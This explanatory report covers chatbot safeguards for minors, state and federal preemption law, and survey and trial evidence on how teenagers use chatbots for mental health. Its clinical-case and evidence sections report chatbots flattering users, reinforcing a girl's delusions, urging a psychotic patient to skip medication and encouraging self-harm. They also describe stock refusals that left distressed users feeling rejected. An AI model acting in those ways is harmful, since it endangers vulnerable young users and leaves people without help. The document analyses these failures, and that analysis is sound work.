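# Chatbot safeguards for minors and mental-health advice: what the rules require and whether states may make them

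## What are chatbot safeguards for minors, and why does it matter who may require them?

Chatbot safeguards for minors are the measures that companies, parents and governments use to keep AI chatbots from harming users under 18, especially in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and other mental-health topics. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) defines chatbots as systems that process what a user enters and respond with simulated conversation. As of August 2026, Ambrose, who writes for a technology think tank, had counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several more in Congress. Companies chose to build some safeguards themselves, but the legal dispute is over which government may require them.

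Suppose a 14-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot that she wants to stop eating. She may mean a diet or a religious fast, or she may be at the start of an eating disorder, and the chatbot will reply within seconds in any case. A good reply might ask her what is going on and steer her toward a parent, a doctor or a helpline, while a bad one would give her dieting tips. The company that trained the underlying model, the company that runs the app, her parents and her state can all affect which reply she gets, though by very different means.

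### How a chatbot is made

The chatbot's core is an AI model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that would take some AI rules away from the states for three years, defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". In other words, a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer combines these numbers with the text of the conversation so far and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The model has no line of code that fixes what happens when a child mentions not eating, so nobody can correct its response by editing that line, as they might in an ordinary program.

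Training is the process that sets the weights, and its first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer starts with roughly random weights and an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the computer checks what probability the model gave to the word that came next, then adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which is a different skill from giving good advice. A web-sized collection will include medical pages on eating disorders and forum threads that glamorise them, so after pretraining alone, a model might continue the girl's message in the style of either.

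Fine-tuning changes the same weights further, with far less data and a narrower purpose. The developer may train the model on example conversations, or have people and, increasingly, other models score its replies, then shift the weights toward the kinds of reply that scored well. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond like a helpful assistant, and a developer can use it to make a concerned reply to the girl much more likely than a meal plan. But training only changes probabilities, so a model that gives the good reply nearly every time can still give the bad one when she words her message oddly or returns to the subject forty messages later.

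The girl uses the model only through a company's product, and that whole product, including the model, is the AI system. When she presses send, the app places her message after standing instructions that she cannot see, which might call for special care with talk of food and weight. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may scan the message for signs of self-harm and trigger a fixed reply with a helpline number. An output filter may check the model's reply and block it. Her account settings may apply stricter rules for under-18s, provided that she gave her real age or the company has some form of age assurance, meaning any way of verifying or estimating age. A company can add, change or remove any of these system-level safeguards without changing the model's weights.

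One model can also be used in many systems. The same weights might power a homework helper with strict filters and a companion chatbot with hardly any. A companion chatbot is a product that simulates a continuing human-like relationship. The girl could send both products the same sentence and get quite different answers. A change to the weights affects every product that adopts the new version, while a filter protects only the users of the app that has it.

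### Who could act

The company that trained the model is its developer. It can change the model's weights by training on different data or fine-tuning again with conversations like the girl's in mind. The company that makes the chatbot available to her is the deployer, or operator, and it controls the instructions, filters and settings. Often one company is both, as when a large AI laboratory runs its own app. In other cases the operator is a small firm that pays to send its users' messages to another company's model.

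People already disagree about how much an operator can do alone. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, a briefing from an advocacy group that opposes the House draft, says that deployers have no access to training data or model weights and that all core safety work falls to the developer. The first claim is true of a small firm that rents a model, but not of a laboratory that runs its own app, or of a firm that downloads a model with published weights and fine-tunes it on its own machines. Under the House draft, the firm that fine-tunes a model would become the developer of the new version. A company's label therefore depends on what it did to the weights, and one company can easily be both a developer and a deployer. The second claim rests on the technical premise that all core safety work happens in training, and the system-level safeguards described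 above are the obvious reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of harm.

Her parents can act only through controls that somebody else has built. Ambrose would rely mainly on such controls, including time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can find and understand. Ambrose also wants Congress to require a "child flag" in phones and computers. A parent would set it once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it, so the chatbot company would not have to collect proof of age from everyone. But the flag would be optional, and it would not protect a girl whose parents never switched it on or who borrowed a friend's phone. Parental controls also help with the conversation about food only if they cover that subject, which a time limit does not.

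A state can't directly change a chatbot's weights or settings, but it can order companies to change them and penalise those that refuse. It can also leave the matter to its courts, where a family that blames a chatbot for an injury can sue under the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and defective products. Some states have gone further and passed statutes specifically about chatbots and minors.

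### What a state may do, and what Congress may undo

States can protect children's health under their general power to govern, which lawyers call the "police power". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that this power covers regulation for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no equivalent and must rely on a specific power granted by the Constitution, such as the power over commerce between the states. States license doctors and therapists under the police power, and a statute on how a chatbot must respond to a 14-year-old who talks about not eating would rest on the same power.

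Congress can still override such a statute. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and lawyers use the term preemption when a valid federal law displaces a state law. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement if they conclude that federal rules fill a whole field and leave no room for state additions, that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

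Congress often pairs a preemption clause with a savings clause, which lists the state laws it means to leave in force. For example, a federal statute might bar all state laws on chatbots but add that nothing in it affects state laws on child safety. The girl's protection under state law would then depend on whether "child safety" covers a rule about eating disorders that applies to users of every age. Duke University (2022), in a short guide to preemption, cautions that the effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its wording.

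Even a carefully worded preemption clause may not settle which state laws survive. Adkins and colleagues cite *Geier v. American Honda*, a 2000 Supreme Court decision in which federal car-safety rules displaced injury lawsuits that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. Courts have sometimes favoured the states by presuming that Congress does not mean to displace their historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". A state defending a child-health law would naturally invoke this presumption. But the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since followed that suggestion, while one has kept the presumption for areas that states have historically regulated, so a state drafting a chatbot law today cannot know which approach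 its judges will take.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot displace state law by itself. President Trump signed an order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order did not preempt any of those laws, could not have done so, and did not purport to. Some headlines nevertheless gave the impression that it had. The order directs federal officials to challenge state laws in court and to look for grants that they could withhold from states whose AI laws the administration dislikes. This pressure may well persuade a state to drop a bill, but an enacted statute stays in force until a court blocks it, the state repeals it, or federal law displaces it.

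The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) makes the same point and adds that Congress has not delegated to the president the power to preempt state AI rules. A federal agency can issue regulations that displace state law if it acts within authority Congress has delegated to it, and the December order also instructs the Federal Communications Commission to start considering an AI transparency standard that would do so. The order does not establish whether any existing statute gives an agency that much authority over AI.

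Adkins and colleagues record that supporters of broad preemption cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents cite room for policy experiments, closer democratic accountability, and the role of state common law in compensating injured people. A company that offers one chatbot app nationwide could face dozens of different rules on how to answer the same message from a teenager. But displacing a state rule leaves nothing in its place unless Congress also writes a federal one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the House draft because it combines broad preemption with detailed duties on catastrophic risk but has no child-safety provisions.

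### Training rules and output rules

Whether a federal statute would displace a state law depends partly on what the state law regulates. A training rule, such as California's AB 2013, is a legal rule about how a developer trains a model or what data it uses. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the House draft from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post high-level summaries of their training data. It requires only disclosure and doesn't restrict how developers train their models. But the duty applies to training, and a firm that only rents a model would have no training data of its own to summarise.

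An output rule governs what a chatbot may or must say to users. For example, a state might require a chatbot to refer users to 988, the national crisis line, whenever they write about suicide. An operator could comply by using a classifier to detect such messages and responding with a fixed message, without changing the model's weights.

The House draft would bar states from regulating model development but let them regulate deployment. The central dispute is over laws that are harder to classify, such as a ban on chatbots that encourage a minor to harm herself. The ban covers a chatbot's output, but if a company can obey it only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a rule about development. Trahan's office says the draft preserves state laws on deployment and use, while ARI argues that companies can comply with this kind of ban only by training the model differently. Bullock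 concludes that the draft might or might not preempt the many state chatbot laws that name "operators" but would realistically require companies to train or fine-tune a model.

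## How often do young people ask chatbots about mental health, and how good are the answers?

Quite a few teenagers ask chatbots about their mental health. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, using the research institute RAND's nationally representative panel. They asked whether respondents had ever gone to an AI chatbot for mental-health advice, which they explained as advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% said yes, or about 8 million people. That total includes adults aged 18 to 21, among whom the share was 24.1%. The published population weights imply a share of about 16% for those aged 12 to 17, or roughly one minor in six.

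Use seems to have grown quickly. In February and March 2025, largely the same team asked 1,058 people of the same ages a similar question, and 13.1% said they had used generative AI for mental health advice (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*). (The later paper dates this survey to 2024, which makes the rise look slower than it was.) Splitting the result by age in the same way suggests that the share of minors roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%, while the share of 18- to 21-year-olds barely changed from 22.2%. The doubling should be treated with some caution because the earlier survey reached only 147 people aged 18 to 21, which makes the age split rough, and because the later question added stress to the list of feelings, which probably brought in some students who were only worried about an exam.

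Regular use shows little sign of growth. Among respondents who had ever sought advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% in early 2025 to 42.8% in November. Multiplying each figure by the share of respondents who had ever sought advice puts monthly users at between 8% and 9% of all respondents both times. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from people who tried it and seldom went back.

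Of the young people who had sought mental-health advice from a chatbot by November, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. This is a problem for the parental controls that Ambrose favours, because a parent who doesn't know that a child confides in a chatbot has little reason to look for the controls.

### Why the estimates range so widely

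In the autumn of 2025, Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 what they had ever used chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% had used them for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. That 12% is reasonably close to the 16% implied by the RAND panel, given Pew's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points and the different wording.

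Other surveys have produced much larger numbers. The child-safety advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 9- to 17-year-olds for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. Some of the difference from Pew may be due to growth, because Common Sense began its survey five months later. But "personal problems" would also cover a quarrel with a friend, and the definition of AI shown to the children included search summaries and writing assistants as well as chatbots.

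The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found that nearly three in five students at schools in its programmes had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, an even higher share. This wording covers conversations on any subject, so it could include a student who was stressed about chemistry and asked for help with it. The schools were also not a national sample.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) reported that 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support. The sample, according to Futurism, was 1,000 high-school students. Asking about friends inflates such a figure considerably. Suppose 12% of students have used AI this way, as in Pew's survey, and each respondent thinks of three friends. If friends' habits are independent, the chance that at least one of the four has done so is 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40%. The CDT and Pew figures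 could therefore reflect similar rates of use.

| Survey | Period | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
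| McBain and colleagues | Nov 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | Mar 2026 | 1,032 American AI users aged 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| The Jed Foundation | Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | Over 5,500 students in 21 schools and districts | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
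| CDT | 2024–25 school year | 1,000 American high-school students | They or a friend used AI for mental health support | 42% |

Estimates differ most strikingly in England. According to Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, one in four of nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales had turned to chatbots for mental health support. An Oxford study by Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support*, found only 2.7% among 24,132 students at English schools and colleges, surveyed between February and May 2025. These students were fairly young, 14 on average, and were asked only about the past year, but the framing of the question probably matters more. Most researchers ask what people do with AI and offer emotional support as one of the answers. The Oxford team asked which kinds of mental health support students had accessed, and listed AI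 alongside websites and specialist services. A student who told ChatGPT "I feel awful" may not think of that as accessing support. The team acknowledge that their approach may have made the estimate conservative. A review cited in Dolan (2026), *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users.

The Oxford study is more useful for describing who these students are. They were more likely than their classmates to have self-harmed, to feel lonely often and to go without enough food. About 92% had also sought help elsewhere, and nearly half had used formal health or social care services. The other 52 of the 662 students (8%) had used only the chatbot, so they are the least likely to have someone else correct a bad answer.

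### Companion apps and company

Surveys of "AI companions" mostly measure the wish for company rather than requests for advice. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of American teenagers had used one at least once, based on an April and May 2025 survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), respondents saw companions described as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and the category included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. The 72% therefore reflects a way of using chatbots more than the use of dedicated companion apps like Character.AI or Replika.

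Education Week (2025) reported that about a third of these users had used companions for social interaction, and only a little over one in ten for mental health advice or emotional support. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, notes that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the survey was done.

General-purpose chatbots seem to matter more than companion apps for mental-health advice. Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, and 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools not designed for that purpose. In Common Sense's 2026 survey, 40% of all the children surveyed named ChatGPT as the AI they used most. A state law that covered only companion apps could easily miss most of these conversations.

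### What OpenAI has disclosed

Chatbot companies can examine conversations directly, without relying on what young people remember and are willing to admit in surveys. OpenAI did this in October 2025. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. A German news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, gives a total of 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.2 million people every week. heise describes the 0.15% as a share of conversations, which is different from a share of users because someone who mentions suicide in one conversation may have many others that week about other subjects.

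The word "explicit" in the definition would also exclude users who only hint at suicide. The estimate pools users of all ages, and the rate among teenagers could well be higher. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which one in five American high-school students had considered attempting suicide. That figure can't be converted into a weekly rate for ChatGPT, and only the company has the data to calculate one.

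OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). According to the Thai news outlet PostToday (2026), the report found that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch. Time spent is a poor guide to distress, since a message about suicide takes seconds to write.

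### How good the answers are

A chatbot can fail a 14-year-old who says she wants to stop eating by giving her a dangerous answer, such as dieting tips, or by refusing to discuss the subject and leaving her without help. Testers need to count both kinds of failure, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score if they counted only dangerous answers.

Refusals can harm users. Dolan describes a 2024 interview study of 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. They valued it as an "emotional sanctuary", but its safety guardrails sometimes left them feeling rejected. A teenager who finally confides in a chatbot and gets a stock reply might reasonably conclude that there is no point in telling anyone.

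Most young users say they find chatbot advice helpful. In the November 2025 survey, 91.7% of those who had sought advice called it helpful, though only 25.0% called it very helpful. The only other choices were "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful". The Oxford team included a neutral option, which 31.4% of students chose, while 55.9% found the support helpful and 12.8% found it unhelpful. The lack of a neutral option may explain much of the higher American figure. McBain and colleagues also suspect that users may rate chatbots highly for flattering them. A girl with an eating disorder, for example, might give a chatbot a high rating because it agreed with her.

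Expert scoring avoids this problem, and OpenAI has published some results. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain ChatGPT's default model, and that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted dropped by 65% to 80%. In suicide-related conversations, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. heise adds that this test compared two versions of GPT-5 on 1,000 critical conversations. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model.

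This is a large improvement within one company's product, and it shows that training can change how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. The remaining 9% is harder to interpret because OpenAI both wrote the rules and reported the score, and a response could break the rules by being dangerous or merely unhelpful. The test conversations were also critical cases, so the 9% doesn't imply that over 100,000 of the 1.2 million people a week get a bad answer. The true number could be much lower, or higher if real conversations go wrong in ways that the test cases don't capture.

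OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protections and notifications to parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some had got worse with the new teen mode.

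The overall rating combines judgements about many hazards and comes from an organisation that campaigns on the issue, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 91%. The institute's result on parental alerts is more specific. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. If each account had an independent one-in-two chance of triggering an alert, twelve accounts in a row would produce none about once in 4,000 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A single fault affecting all new accounts would explain the result well, and accounts that a teenager had used for months might behave differently. The alert result also doesn't measure the quality of the chatbot's replies, because a chatbot can answer a suicidal teenager well and still fail to send her parents the alert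 that this product had promised.

Children's own reports give a rough check on how chatbots answer in real conversations. In Common Sense's 2026 survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said one had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Just over half of that 17% had not told a trusted adult. The question covers sexual and violent material as well as bad advice, so the figure isn't a failure rate for mental-health advice. It also leaves out harmful answers that the child liked.

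Scripted tests can also miss dangerous replies because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain question one time in fifty. A tester who asks once will miss it 98% of the time, and would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sound test therefore repeats each question many times. It also grades questions by risk, from a request for statistics for a school essay to a statement of intent, because a refusal that makes sense at one level of risk can be useless at another.

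Results also go out of date. OpenAI's October 2025 scores are for versions of GPT-5 and don't measure a teen product the company launched ten months later. The institute's before-and-after comparison suggests that an update can weaken some protections even when the company presents it as a safety improvement.

Tests probably differ most from real use in the length of the conversation. A tester usually sends one prompt and scores the reply, whereas a teenager may bring up suicide after an hour of talking about school. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards so that they "remain reliable in long conversations" and looking for ways to carry warning signs over from one chat to the next. Perhaps fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's teenage users chat for more than three hours at a stretch, but single-prompt tests reveal almost nothing about the replies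 those teenagers get.

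## Is there evidence that chatbots harm young people?

There is evidence of harm, but most of the evidence about minors can't establish cause. Doctors have described teenagers whose illness came to involve a chatbot, and researchers have found that distressed young people rely on chatbots more than other young people do. Randomised trials can isolate a chatbot's effect, but the main ones so far enrolled adults or university students. In the largest, a month of daily personal conversations with a chatbot made people lonelier on average.

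### Deaths and clinical cases

The most serious evidence concerns individual deaths. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family said the chatbot gradually presented itself as his closest confidant. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to a child and whether a safeguard failed, but not whether the child would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. Lawsuits over such deaths also have to address that question.

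Clinicians usually know much more about a patient's history. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard voices. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment, and doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder.

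Aquilina also lists earlier anxiety and suicidal thoughts, a family history of mood disorder, bullying, pressure at school, a probable virus and highly caffeinated energy drinks. The order of events is also unclear. The girl said she used to stay up talking to the chatbot for five hours at night. Lost sleep can trigger mania, but sleeplessness and constant talking are also symptoms of it, so those nights may have been a cause of her illness, an early sign of it, or both. Aquilina concludes only that unregulated access to chatbots may help to trigger or prolong serious illness alongside other risk factors.

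*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which it is easier to trace how a chatbot may have caused harm. A 19-year-old man already diagnosed with psychosis began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. The two psychiatrists think this probably contributed to his poor response to treatment, but note that he may also have skipped doses because he didn't accept that he was ill. He improved after they switched him to injections, limited his chatbot use and steered him to a support group, but they did all of this together, so his recovery doesn't show how much the chatbot had contributed.

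Cases like these establish that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion or undermine treatment, but not how often this happens. Nobody knows how many 13-year-olds ask a chatbot about past lives, get an equally foolish answer and stay well.

### Surveys, and why distressed users are not proof of harm

Surveys can show whether depression is more common among people who use AI. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, none of them minors. Those who used AI daily had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, and the association was stronger among younger users. But people who already feel low may turn to chatbots, which could produce this correlation even if chatbots don't cause depression.

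Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed, and that 40% of the distressed confide in a chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest. The chatbot's users will then be 80 distressed teenagers and 80 others, so half of them are distressed. Among the 840 teenagers who don't use it, 120 are distressed, or about 14%. A survey would therefore find distress three and a half times as common among users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

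The chatbot could even be helping. If it relieved the distress of 20 of those 80 users, 60 of the 160 users (37.5%) would still be distressed, and the product would still look harmful in a survey. Selection can also hide harm, for example if careful parents keep the most fragile children away from chatbots.

Far less selection than this could explain the association in American adults. If 10% of adults without depression used AI daily and 12.6% of those with depression did, that difference of under three percentage points would be enough to give daily users 30% greater odds of depression. This doesn't mean that selection explains the whole result.

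Some findings on adolescents are consistent with selection, meaning that young people who are already struggling turn to chatbots. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that emotional abuse is associated with stronger dependence on AI in a cross-sectional sample of adolescents. Dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to cause abuse, so the child's circumstances probably lead to the dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), cites a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning, so the reason for using AI seems to matter more than the hours spent on it.

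The evidence on disordered eating is thinner. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 600 Pakistani students in which exposure to AI-generated content was associated with lower self-esteem and body satisfaction, and a study of Mexican youth that linked AI use to lower body satisfaction. Neither result shows how common eating disorders are, and exposure to AI-generated content can include idealised pictures as well as conversations. A qualitative study of chatbots' answers to adolescents' questions about food and weight is more relevant to a 14-year-old who says she wants to stop eating. The answers often followed society's ideals of appearance instead of clinical guidance, even when the question suggested harmful behaviour.

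The most direct figures on self-harm come from a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, also in the review. Of these, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, with higher rates among younger respondents. Selection is less of a problem here because the survey asked what the chatbot said, not how the child felt. The answers still depend on memory and on what a child counts as encouragement, and they don't establish how many went on to hurt themselves. Nagata and colleagues judge that current evidence does not indicate that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

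### Following the same people over time

Longitudinal studies survey the same people more than once, so researchers can check whether distress or chatbot use came first. The most relevant one in the review followed Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is the best evidence that minors who are already distressed are more likely to turn to chatbots, but it doesn't rule out harm, because an average over a large group could easily miss severe harm to a few of its members. "Dependence" is also a loose measure in this field. One scale that Nagata and colleagues suggest to clinicians includes questions about restlessness without AI and about trouble completing work without it, and the second may reflect a student's difficulty with a school subject rather than dependence.

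Adults show a different pattern. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this companionship may have made them lonelier.

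Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being, but it had an indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey reported lower well-being. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use at the start would be about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route, a tiny difference.

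Zhang and colleagues attribute the link mainly to less time with other people. But they measured later chatbot use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey. A person whose friends had moved away might use chatbots more, see people less and feel worse for that reason alone. The team adjusted for dropout, but 63% of the original participants were missing, so a bias of this size would be hard to exclude.

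The effect may also differ between users. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness later. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted higher loneliness. Students with good support in real life saw more benefit and less risk, so chatbots may help isolated students least, though they most need help.

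### Randomised trials

A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning participants to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, so what the researchers assigned probably caused any later difference between them.

The best-known of these trials is probably the one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults, 40 years old on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with real people, even after the team adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether participants typed or spoke and what kind of topic they discussed. The result about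 heavy use is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may well have talked for longer.

The randomised comparisons provide little evidence of harm. The March 2025 version of the paper reports slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics, but another version of its abstract, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any assigned condition. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't compare using one with not using one. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than five hours a night.

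A later analysis of the same participants does use the random assignment. Shi and colleagues report that among people assigned personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with AI rose 11.6%. People assigned impersonal topics hardly changed. Stated preferences may not match behaviour, and preferring AI isn't in itself a harm. Still, a teenager who made the same shift would be less likely to tell an adult who could help about a problem.

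In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes, to make one chatbot friendlier or more distant to varying degrees. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday with one of the versions. Friendlier versions left people six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, which was the study's main measure of attachment. These versions were also more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to four. People were growing more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

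The strongest evidence of actual harm comes from France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that they enjoyed the conversations.

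With a sample that large, even a small effect will be statistically clear. The team's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), estimated that the study could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on a ten-point loneliness scale had a standard deviation of 2.5, that would be 0.15 of a point. The control group also had no daily task, and people who dwell on their problems every day might feel worse whether they type to a chatbot or write in a diary. The plan lists rumination as a possible mechanism.

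*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian trial that assigned 296 first-semester university students to text daily with a supportive chatbot, text with a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after the chatbot than after journaling, but that after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

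Another small trial found no effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks. With about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably not have detected an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so it does not rule out a small harm like the one the French team could detect.

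### Evidence of benefit

Some experiments have found benefits from companion chatbots. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a caring chatbot and tested it on adults. According to Sasin's summary of the research, it eased loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did, and helped lonelier people more, but the relief was temporary. This is compatible with the French result, because chatbot conversations can ease loneliness for an evening but leave someone lonelier after a month if they replace time with friends.

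The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots built for therapy, which deliver a specific treatment such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, than for companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds the stronger evidence is for therapy chatbots' short-term relief of symptoms, but warns that many of the earlier trials were small and used varied methods. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial across several universities, the sense of belonging rose among students given a well-being app called Flourish and stayed roughly flat in the control group. The analysis included students who barely opened the app, which makes the result more credible. But a good trial of one supervised product gives parents very little information about ChatGPT, and university students are older than the children the state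 laws aim to protect.

Young users' high ratings of chatbot advice are weak evidence that their health improved, because the French participants also enjoyed conversations that left them worse off on average. The ratings do suggest that many young people would miss the conversations.

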